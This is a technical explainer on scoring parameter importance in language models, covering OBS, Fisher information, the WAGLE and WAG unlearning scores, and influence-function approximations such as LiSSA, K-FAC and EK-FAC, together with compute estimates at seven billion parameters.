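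The OBS formula fits this smaller problem better than the original one because the error is exactly quadratic and its gradient is exactly zero at the original weights. But the score now measures damage to one layer's output, which may affect the rest of the model a lot or hardly at all.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to changes in its weights. Its diagonal has one entry per weight:

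Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over prompts x and over answers y that the model generates. The full matrix F also contains the average products of the slopes for different weights. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change δ in the weights shifts the output distribution by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the diagonal approximation, which ignores the products between different weights, setting weight i to zero therefore shifts the distribution by about ½Fᵢwᵢ². This is the OBD formula with Fᵢ in place of the curvature.

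The diagonal takes little compute and memory because it needs only squared gradients and one stored number per weight. Many researchers also take the answers from a dataset instead of generating them, which gives the empirical Fisher. This can differ greatly from the Fisher computed with the model's own answers. If a model is confident in an answer that the dataset marks as wrong, its own answers can give small gradients and the dataset's answer a large one.

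The diagonal ignores interactions between weights, as OBD does. Fᵢ also depends on the scale of the weight. In the earlier ReLU example, Fᵢ falls to a quarter for the doubled weights, although the network's outputs stay the same. The product Fᵢwᵢ² does not change.

Squaring the slopes also discards their sign. Suppose two training examples have slopes of +1 and −1 along one weight, and both have slopes of +1 along another. Both weights get a Fisher score of 1, but a training step on the two examples together would move only the second weight. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) account for this by dividing the size of the average slope by the square root of the average squared slope, which gives the two weights scores of 0 and about 1. They use such scores to pick the 0.1% of weights to update when a model learns a new task.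 They argue that Fisher information suits weights near an optimum, and that a model facing a new task is usually not at one.

Fisher scores can still be very informative about where learning will happen. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) computed them for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, before training it on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher scores included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, whereas a random choice would be expected to include 1%. Training only the top 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and did much better than training a random set of the same size. This is good evidence that the chosen weights are enough for learning, but it does not show that the model's existing mathematical ability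 is stored in them. Zhang and colleagues also note that other small sets might work.

### Breaking a model and locating a behaviour

A weight can matter because the whole model breaks without it, or because one particular behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model scores 80% on both mathematics and coding. Deleting weight A brings both scores to zero, while deleting weight B brings mathematics down to 20% and leaves coding at 80%. A looks more important if we measure only mathematics, but only the result for B suggests a special role in mathematics. To show that a weight is responsible for a behaviour, an experiment therefore has to test the model's other abilities as well as that behaviour.

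OBS and OBD measure general importance, since they estimate how deleting a weight affects the overall training loss. The Fisher diagonal similarly estimates how much a weight matters to the model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts. Choosing only mathematical prompts makes the scores relevant to mathematics, but a weight that every task needs will still score highly.

OBS can be adapted to a single behaviour. If f is the query's measured quantity, multiplying its gradient by the OBS movement gives

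change in f ≈ −(wⱼ/[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) × (H⁻¹∇f)ⱼ

If f in the two-weight example depends only on weight 2, with a slope of 1, deleting weight 1 still changes f by +0.5, because weight 2 moves to compensate. The estimated effect of the deletion is correct, but saying that weight 1 was responsible for the behaviour would be misleading.

### WAGLE: choosing weights for unlearning

In *WAGLE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a score for unlearning, the attempt to remove some knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. Unlearning uses two sets of data, each with its own loss. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model loses the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss ℓ_r is the ordinary loss on data that represents what the model should keep.

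WAGLE's objective has two levels. A list ε multiplies the weights one by one, and θ*(ε) is the set of weights that minimises the retain loss with those multipliers in place. The score is the resulting change in the forget loss:

ℓ_f(ε ⊙ θ*(ε)) − ℓ_f(θ*(1)), where θ*(ε) minimises ℓ_r(ε ⊙ θ)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε = 1 gives the original model. Like OBS, the method changes one weight and then readjusts the rest. Unlike in OBS, the readjustment protects one set of abilities while the score measures the loss of another.

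Working out the readjustment requires the inverse Hessian of the retain loss. Jia and colleagues replace that Hessian with γI, a single constant γ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This treats every weight as having the same curvature and none as interacting. For weight i, the score becomes

Sᵢ ∝ θᵢ gᵢ − (1/γ) rᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of the forget loss and rᵢ the slope of the retain loss. The part θᵢgᵢ estimates how strongly the forget loss responds to a proportional change in the weight. The part with rᵢ is meant to account for keeping the other abilities. The method ranks weights by the size of Sᵢ, ignoring its sign, and unlearning then updates only those at the top.

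Besides saving computation, the approximations change the result. If the retain loss has a single minimum, an exact solution would give every weight a score of zero for any small change, because the readjustment would undo the change. For example, if ε multiplies a weight by 1.01, the readjustment can divide it by 1.01 and restore the original model. The derivation also assumes that the original model minimises the retain loss, in which case rᵢ is zero and only θᵢgᵢ is left. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how useful the score is than the derivation is.

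The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two weights both equal 0.1. The first has a forget slope of 2 and a retain slope of 0, so it affects only forgetting, while the second has both slopes equal to 1. With γ = 10,000, their scores are 0.2 and about 0.1, and the first weight ranks higher. With γ = 0.01, their scores are 0.2 and −99.9, and the second ranks higher. Jia and colleagues used γ = 10⁻⁶ on two tasks, 10⁴ on a third and 10⁶ on a fourth. They list the lack of a precise estimate of the Hessian diagonal as one of the method's limitations.

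Their most detailed comparison used LLaMA2-7B-chat and TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictional authors. They combined each way of choosing weights with three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on the rest. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples in preference training. PO trains the model to give replies such as "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average forgetting score, then the average score for retained abilities. Higher is better for both, and the original model scored 0.245 and 0.904.

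| Weights updated | GradDiff | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.516, 0.812 | 0.958, 0.562 | 0.723, 0.889 |
| Random choice | 0.495, 0.809 | 0.955, 0.423 | 0.719, 0.877 |
| Largest weights | 0.249, 0.902 | 0.267, 0.896 | 0.588, 0.473 |
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.275, 0.882 | 0.329, 0.863 | 0.663, 0.706 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 0.317, 0.866 | 0.940, 0.680 | 0.722, 0.867 |
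| WAGLE | 0.535, 0.813 | 0.960, 0.619 | 0.742, 0.894 |

WAGLE had the best forgetting score with every unlearning method and kept slightly more of the model's other abilities than updating all the weights did. The rules borrowed from pruning did badly. With GradDiff and NPO, updating the largest weights preserved the model's abilities mainly because the model forgot almost nothing. WAGLE's forgetting score beat that of random selection by only 0.005 to 0.04. Its clearest gain over random selection was in the abilities retained with NPO.

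The gains were larger on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, with a different 7-billion-parameter model. With GradDiff, WAGLE raised the share of hazardous questions answered wrongly to 68.7%, compared with 65.6% when updating every weight. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 55.3% instead of 44.6%. Some of this improvement may come simply from updating fewer weights, because the WMDP results include no comparison with a random choice of weights.

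WAGLE's experiments measure both what the model forgets and what it keeps, so they are relevant to which weights are responsible for a behaviour. But they are weak evidence about location, because the method worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights, or at least 5.6 billion in a model of this size. Among the selected weights, the MLP layers and the attention layers' value and output matrices were overrepresented, and the query and key matrices were underrepresented. The results support updating the selected weights during unlearning, but they don't show that the forgotten facts were stored there.

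### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

At the other extreme, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, changed only a few thousand weights. Their score, WAG, is

WAGᵢ = −θᵢ ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ

where ℓ is the loss on the task of interest. Apart from the sign, it has the same form as the θᵢgᵢ part of the WAGLE score. Increasing a weight by 1% changes the loss by about −0.01 × WAGᵢ. Deleting the weight is a change of −100%, so WAGᵢ is also the straight-line estimate of how much the deletion would raise the loss. OBS has no such term because it assumes a gradient of zero.

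Datta and colleagues tested LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on two coding benchmarks, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a test of common sense. They scored every weight in the attention and MLP matrices, then set to zero the weights with the highest, lowest or largest absolute scores. Removing about 1,500 weights from LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in every two million, reduced its performance to nearly zero on most of the benchmarks. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did not consistently cause collapse.

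The damage was often visible in the model's output. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered a problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name over and over. With 4,000 removed, it failed to write the body of a simple function. In another case it stayed fluent but divided $20 among three children instead of four.

The score is much better at identifying sensitive weights than at predicting the effect of deleting them. The lowest scores are negative, so the linear estimate is that deleting those weights would lower the loss, but deleting them also made the models collapse. Datta and colleagues measured task performance rather than loss, but a collapse this severe is hard to reconcile with the estimate. The estimate uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, which is not accurate for a change as large as setting a weight to zero.

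These experiments show that the model breaks without the chosen weights, but not that those weights are specifically responsible for mathematics or coding. Datta and colleagues chose the weights separately for each task, but report no test of whether a model without its "mathematics" weights could still write code. The model's endless repetition suggests more general damage.

The location of the important weights also depends on whether one counts extreme weights or averages the size of the scores. Most of the few thousand extreme weights were in the final layer, but the average size was highest in the early and middle layers.

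WAG, which needs no Hessian, was also about as good as OBS at choosing which weights to keep at higher precision when compressing a model. Datta and colleagues compressed models to 4 bits per weight but kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups at 16 bits, choosing those groups by one score or the other. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved an average of 35.2% of coding problems with WAG and 34.8% with the layer-by-layer OBS score. For Gemma3-12B, the figures were 53.3% and 52.4%. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of the WAG averages, so they do not establish that either score is better.

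An unlearning experiment comes closer to testing responsibility for a behaviour. Datta and colleagues used WAG to choose 75% of the layers and applied GradDiff only to them, again on TOFU. Compared with updating every layer, choosing layers by the size of the score raised Gemma3-12B's main forgetting measure from 0.289 to 0.360 and its score for retained abilities from 0.532 to 0.589, with standard errors of about 0.04 on the retention score. LLaMA3.2-3B also forgot more and kept about the same abilities. They did not compare this with updating a random 75% of the layers, so part of the benefit could come from leaving any quarter of the layers alone.

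## Why is the exact calculation out of reach at seven billion parameters?

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so its size grows with the square of the parameter count D. For D = 7 × 10⁹, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 196 exabytes, or 196 billion gigabytes. Because the matrix is symmetric, only about half the entries need to be stored, but they would still take up 98 exabytes.

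Inverting the matrix takes about D³ operations, or 3.4 × 10²⁹. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak low-precision speed of one high-end data-centre GPU, this would take 11 million years. A million such GPUs sharing the work perfectly would need 11 years. Solving the equations for a single query, without computing the whole inverse, still takes about a third as many operations.

The exact calculation requires computing the Hessian as well as inverting it. Koh and Liang put the total on the order of nD² + D³ operations, where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of parameters. Computing the Hessian accounts for the nD² term. With a million examples, that term comes to 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 1,550 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

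Models far smaller than seven billion parameters already run into this problem. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 67 million parameters to study how such models learn grammar. They consider the exact computation infeasible for language models. The table compares one of their models with Koh and Liang's digit classifier and with a seven-billion-parameter model. The storage and time figures are calculated, not measured.

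| Model | Parameters | Entries in the Hessian | Storage | Time to invert at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 7,840 | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 246 megabytes | under a millisecond |
| Grammar model | 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes | 10 years |
| One of 32 equal layers of a 7-billion-parameter model | 219 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 191 petabytes | 330 years |
| The whole 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 196 exabytes | 11 million years |

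Ignoring the curvature between layers cuts the storage by a factor of 32 and the inversion time by a factor of about 1,000, but all 32 layers together still require 6 exabytes and 10,600 years.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

An influence score needs the inverse Hessian only as applied to a vector. Iterative solvers get there by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian itself, which doesn't require the matrix. If the parameters move a tiny distance t along a vector v, the gradient of the average loss changes by about tHv, so

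Hv ≈ (∇J(θ + tv) − ∇J(θ)) / t

This takes two gradients and no D-by-D table. Koh and Liang used an exact version due to Pearlmutter (1994), which differentiates the dot product ∇J·v, a single number, with respect to the parameters to get Hv. For one training example, computing this Hessian-vector product takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The same approach works for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, where the product is JᵀH_yJv averaged over examples. Jv is the change in the network's outputs when the parameters move along v. Multiplying by H_y gives the resulting change in the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Ordinary backpropagation then multiplies by Jᵀ to convert that change into a vector over the parameters.

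### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method uses these products to solve Ht = v, whose solution is t = H⁻¹v. It treats the problem as a search for the lowest point of

½tᵀHt − vᵀt

The slope of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero exactly at the solution. The method goes as follows:

1. Start at t = 0. The residual, v − Ht, is the error that remains in the equation, and at the start it equals v.
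2. Move along the residual until the expression stops falling. Finding how far to move takes one Hessian-vector product.
3. Compute the new residual and add a multiple of the previous direction d, chosen so that the new direction d′ satisfies dᵀHd′ = 0. A move along d′ then leaves the expression at its minimum along d.
4. Repeat from the new position, using the new direction.

Without rounding errors, this method reaches the exact answer in at most D steps. That is at most 7,840 steps for the digit classifier, but it could be seven billion for a seven-billion-parameter model, and each step needs a pass through all the training data. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did. A guaranteed exact answer could therefore take as much compute as seven billion pretraining runs. Far fewer steps usually give a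 good approximation, but even one step over the full corpus takes too much compute.

### LiSSA

The Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm (LiSSA), developed by Agarwal and colleagues, avoids the full pass by sampling. Starting from r₀ = v, it repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

Here G̃ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a small random batch of training examples, λ is the damping, and α is a small constant that keeps the recursion from diverging. Each step draws a new batch, multiplies the current r by G̃ + λI, subtracts α times the result from r, and adds v. If r stopped changing, the equation would reduce to α(G + λI)r = v, so the estimate of the IHVP is αr.

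The idea comes from a series for division. For any number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

LiSSA adds one more term of the matrix version of the series at each step. The table compares the two solvers' estimates of H⁻¹v for the two-parameter Hessian used earlier, H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and v = (1, 0), with no damping, α = 1/3 and the exact matrix in place of random batches. The correct answer is (2/3, −1/3).

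| Steps | Conjugate gradients | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0) | (0.444, −0.111) |
| 2 | (0.667, −0.333) | (0.519, −0.185) |
| 3 | finished | (0.568, −0.235) |
| 10 | finished | (0.661, −0.328) |

LiSSA converges slowly in directions of low curvature. In a direction with damped curvature h, the estimate after j steps falls short of the right value by a fraction (1 − αh)ʲ⁺¹. To guarantee convergence, α must be no larger than one divided by the highest damped curvature. With α at that limit, the estimate in a direction with a thousandth of the highest curvature reaches only 63% of the right value after 1,000 steps, and takes about 4,600 steps to get within 1%. More damping speeds this up by raising the lowest curvature, but it also changes the quantity LiSSA estimates.

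The random batches add noise, so Koh and Liang ran the recursion several times and averaged the results. On the digit classifier, they used 10 runs of 5,000 steps with one image per step. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. For neural networks, Grosse and colleagues warn that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and that it has to start again for every query.

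By a common rule of thumb, computing a gradient takes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with seven billion parameters and batches of 100 sequences of 512 tokens, 5,000 steps would take roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten runs would take 30 hours, and doing this for 100 queries would take about four months. Real hardware runs below its peak speed, a Hessian-vector product can take longer than a gradient, and 5,000 steps may not be enough. Computing one approximate IHVP at this size is still possible, but it takes a lot of compute.

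### Curvature, training gradients and output

The inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) accounts only for the compute needed to handle curvature. Scoring the training examples takes additional compute, and storing a result for every parameter takes space. A method that removes one of these requirements can leave the others unchanged.

The main way to reduce computation for the curvature is to approximate it once per model instead of once per query. Grosse and colleagues fitted a compact approximation called EK-FAC and reused it for every query. With ten queries, it was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including fitting time.

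That saving depends partly on the kind of parameter score. The split by push needs one IHVP per query, but the split by movement needs one per training example. With LiSSA, a million examples would require a million solves of several thousand steps each.

Even if the inverse-Hessian-vector product took no compute, the training gradients would still have to be stored or recomputed. One gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model fills 28 GB at four bytes per number, so the gradients of a million examples fill 28 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues found that saving gradients to disk would not help, because reading one back takes longer than computing it again. But recomputing them for the whole corpus costs as much as pretraining, which they estimated at millions of dollars for 2023 models, and a simple implementation repeats the whole computation for every query.

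Computing gradients only for promising examples can reduce the computation. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warned that this could miss the most interesting cases, where a sequence influences the model through its meaning but shares few words with the query.

Later measurements suggest that filtering documents by word overlap can discard many of the most influential ones. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by EK-FAC influence and by BM25, a standard measure of word overlap. On OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, 28% of the 100 most influential documents were among the top 1,000 by word overlap, so a filter that kept only those 1,000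 would have discarded the other 72%. Keeping the top 20,000 would still have lost about 35%. The influence ranking is an approximation, so some of the discarded documents may not have mattered, but a filter this strict clearly changes the result.

Grosse and colleagues' other remedy was to share each training gradient among many queries. They kept the processed query gradients in memory, computed each training gradient once, compared it with every query gradient, and discarded it. To make the query gradient matrices fit, they stored each one as two thin matrices of rank 32 whose product approximates it. For a 4,096-by-11,008 weight matrix, this reduces 45 million numbers to 483,000. At that rate, a 28 GB query gradient shrinks to about 0.3 GB, and 100 of them fit in 30 GB.

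The compression caused negligible error in the influence scores of a 52-billion-parameter model, but this was a test of total scores. Errors in individual entries can cancel in a total, so the result is weaker support for using the compressed gradients to score single parameters.

Storing the output is a problem only if one keeps a separate score for every parameter. Each pair of query and training example then produces seven billion scores, which take up 28 GB at four bytes each. Keeping one score per layer in a 32-layer model takes 128 bytes per pair. Scoring 100 queries against 100,000 documents would produce 280 petabytes of parameter scores or 1.3 GB of layer scores.

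Once both gradients and the IHVP are in memory, calculating the parameter scores adds little computation, since each score takes a single multiplication. One can therefore inspect the scores for a few pairs, or first add up the gradients of a group of training examples to get one list of seven billion scores for the group. Keeping a full list for every pair in a large search is impractical.

### Deleting weights one at a time

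Direct testing avoids the Hessian. Each test sets one weight to zero, measures the behaviour and restores the weight. If each test took one second, testing all seven billion weights would take 222 years on one machine, or 81 days on 1,000 machines. At the same rate, testing each of 32 layers on one machine would take 32 seconds.

Deleting weights one at a time also fails to reveal weights that can compensate for each other's removal. Finding them requires testing pairs, and seven billion weights form 2.45 × 10¹⁹ pairs. At one second per pair, the tests would take about 780 billion years. Testing all 496 pairs of layers at the same rate would take just over eight minutes.

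OBS scores need the diagonal of the inverse Hessian. Each diagonal entry requires its own linear solve, so scoring every weight would take seven billion solves. WAG scores every weight from a single gradient, so it can help researchers choose which weights to test.

### Measured running times

Published running times from 2026 are for approximate influence on models much smaller than seven billion parameters. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC on five 67-million-parameter models, scoring 2.44 million training sentences for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. Fitting and scoring took 190 GPU-hours on L40S cards, or 38 per model.

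To check the scores, they retrained models without selected groups of sentences. Training 275 models, including the original five, took about 5,700 hours on H100s, a faster type of GPU. The median run took 23 hours. At that rate, retraining once for every sentence would take 56 million GPU-hours. Influence functions approximate that experiment with far less compute.

Anders and colleagues report that each score took much more GPU time for a larger model. Scoring 100,000 documents against one prompt on OLMo2-1B took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs, or 16 hours on one. They cut each document to 300 tokens and had enough compute for only 100 prompts. The full set of experiments, on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, took about 18 days.

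If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search on a seven-billion-parameter model would take very roughly 100 V100-hours per prompt and cover at most 30 million tokens. Searching a trillion tokens would take more than 33,000 times as long, or over three million V100-hours per prompt. Newer GPUs and reusing training gradients across prompts would reduce this considerably, but the estimate illustrates why researchers search only samples of a pretraining corpus.

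Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and researchers have run influence calculations on them for models with seven to eight billion parameters. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on servers with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The fine-tuning sets held about 175,000 and 17,000 examples. They also averaged the log-probability of 100 correct answers, so they needed only one inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) instead of 100. But the resulting scores describe overall mathematics or coding performance and can't be used to explain a particular answer.

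Another option is to leave most of the model out of the calculation. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the IHVP for an entire large language model as intractable. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and computed influence only for the added matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This makes LiSSA feasible, but the calculation can't locate a behaviour among the original weights because it holds them fixed.

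Exact influence for every parameter is therefore infeasible at seven billion parameters, but approximate influence can be computed for much larger models. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues did this for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier work were vision transformers with 300 million. They approximated the curvature, treated everything outside the MLP layers as fixed, and searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. This let them score each sequence and divide its score among the MLP layers, but they did not compute exact scores for individual weights.

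## How do block-diagonal and Kronecker-factored approximations work?

Influence calculations on models with billions of parameters replace the curvature matrix with a much smaller approximation. The block-diagonal approximation ignores curvature between different weight matrices. The Kronecker-factored approximation then builds the remaining curvature for each weight matrix from two small matrices, one describing the weight matrix's inputs and the other describing how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight matrix's outputs.

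### Dropping the curvature between matrices

With each weight matrix as its own parameter block, the block-diagonal approximation replaces one huge inverse with a separate inverse for each matrix.

The block-diagonal approximation alone is not enough for a large language model. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 96 MLP matrices that measure 4,096 × 11,008. Each holds 45 million weights, so its block has 2 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill about 8 petabytes. Inverting one block would take almost three years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dixon and colleagues and *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) both give the size of the individual blocks as the reason for a second approximation.

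Storing only the diagonal of each block takes 180 megabytes for this matrix, but it ignores interactions between the weights, as Optimal Brain Damage does. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, keeps many of those interactions.

### K-FAC: two small matrices in place of one huge one

A layer with weight matrix W turns M inputs, a, into P outputs, s = Wa. Increasing the weight Wᵢⱼ by δ changes output sᵢ by δaⱼ. So if gᵢ is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to sᵢ, the derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole layer is the outer product gaᵀ, a matrix whose MP entries are determined by only M + P numbers.

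For a language model trained in the usual way, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix, so the entry linking weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the slopes along its outputs, which allows the average to be split in two:

average of (gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average of (aⱼaₗ) × average of (gᵢgₖ)

Let A be the M-by-M table of the averages of aⱼaₗ, and S the P-by-P table of the averages of gᵢgₖ. The block is then approximately A ⊗ S, the Kronecker product, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. For a gradient V, arranged in the same shape as W, the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) becomes

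S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

The calculation doesn't require writing out the large matrix. For the Llama matrix, inverting A and S takes about 1.4 × 10¹² operations, or a little over a millisecond at the same speed at which inverting the exact block would take three years.

The independence assumption is usually false, and the resulting error can distort the very quantity that a parameter-level analysis is meant to measure. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and exactly one input is active on each token, with a value of 1. The first input is active on a quarter of tokens, where the slope of the loss with respect to the output has size 3. The second is active on the rest, where the slope has size 1. The average squared slope is 3, and K-FAC applies this average to both inputs.

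| | Curvature along weight 1 | Curvature along weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| K-FAC | 0.75 | 2.25 |

K-FAC assigns each weight the other's curvature. If the query and training gradients are both (1, 1), weight 1 should contribute 0.44 to the influence score and weight 2 should contribute 1.33, but K-FAC swaps these values. The total is 1.78 either way, so a test of total scores would not detect the mistake.

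### EK-FAC: refitting the eigenvalues

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects errors of this kind. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, that do not interact with one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and K-FAC takes the product of their eigenvalues as the curvature along that combined direction.

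EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and throws those products away. It measures the curvature along each direction from the gradients themselves:

Λᵢⱼ = average of [(Q_Sᵀ (gaᵀ) Q_A)ᵢⱼ]²

The columns of Q_A and Q_S are the eigenvectors of A and S. In the two-input example, the eigenvectors lie along the axes of the two weights, so EK-FAC recovers the exact curvatures of 2.25 and 0.75. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), the correction takes one extra pass over the data used for fitting.

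The damped IHVP for a gradient V then takes three operations:

1. Rotate V into the eigenvector coordinates, giving V′ = Q_Sᵀ V Q_A.
2. Divide each entry V′ᵢⱼ by Λᵢⱼ + λ.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.

Damping requires no further approximation, because adding λ to the diagonal of a matrix adds λ to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. This shrinks the inverse's multiplier by 9% in a direction of average curvature and by 91% in a direction with a hundredth of that curvature.

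*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC is at least as close to the true block as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. It can still be wrong, because the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S need not be those of the true block. Suppose the inputs are (2, 1) half the time, with a squared slope of 3, and (2, −1) the other half, with a squared slope of 1. Then

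exact block = [[8, 2], [2, 2]], EK-FAC = [[8, 0], [0, 2]]

Here the refitted eigenvalues equal K-FAC's, and both methods miss the interaction. For the query gradient q = (1, 0) and training gradient r = (0, 1), the exact score is −1/6, but both approximations give zero.

A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a sequence's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. A sequence of 512 tokens would have 512 times the curvature of one token if these terms were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the dependence between tokens to differ by direction. Directions related to grammatical roles might vary almost independently from token to token, while those related to a document's topic would stay similar throughout. They therefore fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then refitted the eigenvalues using the summed gradients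 of whole sequences. This gives unbiased estimates of the curvature along each eigenvector, but it can still miss interactions between eigenvectors.

### What the approximation takes to store

EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and the MP refitted eigenvalues. As a multiple of the number of weights, that is

(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

The ratio is about 4.1 for the 4,096-by-11,008 matrix. It is smallest for a square matrix, at 3, and reaches 5.25 when one side is four times as long as the other.

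| Stored for one 4,096-by-11,008 matrix | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 petabytes |
| Diagonal only | 45 million | 180 megabytes |
| K-FAC | 138 million | 552 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | 183 million | 732 megabytes |

For all the MLP and attention matrices of the Llama model, EK-FAC would need about 96 GB.

### The 2023 pipeline

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their procedure was as follows:

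1. Fit EK-FAC once for each model.
2. For each query, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, and apply the damped inverse to it.
3. Compress the processed gradient of each weight matrix to rank 32.
4. Take the dot product of each candidate training gradient with every compressed query gradient.

The compression works because query gradients have low rank. A query with 50 tokens gives a sum of at most 50 outer products, so the gradient of each weight matrix has rank at most 50, far below the thousands its dimensions allow. Plain K-FAC would preserve that rank because it only multiplies the gradient by A⁻¹ and S⁻¹. EK-FAC divides entry by entry, which can raise the rank, so compressing the result to rank 32 can lose information.

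*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the training gradients instead. It projects them onto a smaller space built from the EK-FAC eigenvectors and stores each component as a single bit.

The training gradient is a sum over tokens, so each layer's score can also be split among the tokens of the training sequence. The split shows which part of a text accounts for a high score at a given layer.

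Token scores need careful reading because the update at one token also depends on earlier tokens, through the layer's inputs, and on later tokens, through the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs. Each score is also assigned to the position where the model makes a prediction, one token before the one it predicts. For a query about the composition of water, the simple split highlighted the word "of". Grosse and colleagues also estimated the effect of erasing a token as an input or as a prediction target. This gave the highest scores to "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a target, which makes more sense.

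### What the pipeline left out

Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to MLP weights because these make up most of a transformer's parameters and because Meng and colleagues had traced factual knowledge to the MLP layers in 2022. They acknowledged that this restriction probably missed some patterns of influence. A layer with a low score may still contain attention heads that are responsible for the behaviour being located.

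Many later researchers have kept the restriction to MLP layers. Dixon and colleagues and *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* both use only the MLP projections. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a calculation over selected MLP layers with Kronfluence, the software package for the 2023 method. EK-FAC works for any weight matrix, though, and *Under the Influence* describes fitting it to every linear layer except the one that produces the word predictions.

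The search also left out most of the pretraining corpus, covering only ten million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. To choose a sample size, Grosse and colleagues scanned 5 million sequences and fitted a curve to the highest scores. For most queries, they estimated that about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain ten with scores as high as the top ten from their word-overlap filter. By that estimate, the sample was large enough to match the filter, but they thought it likely that they had missed more influential sequences in the rest of the corpus.

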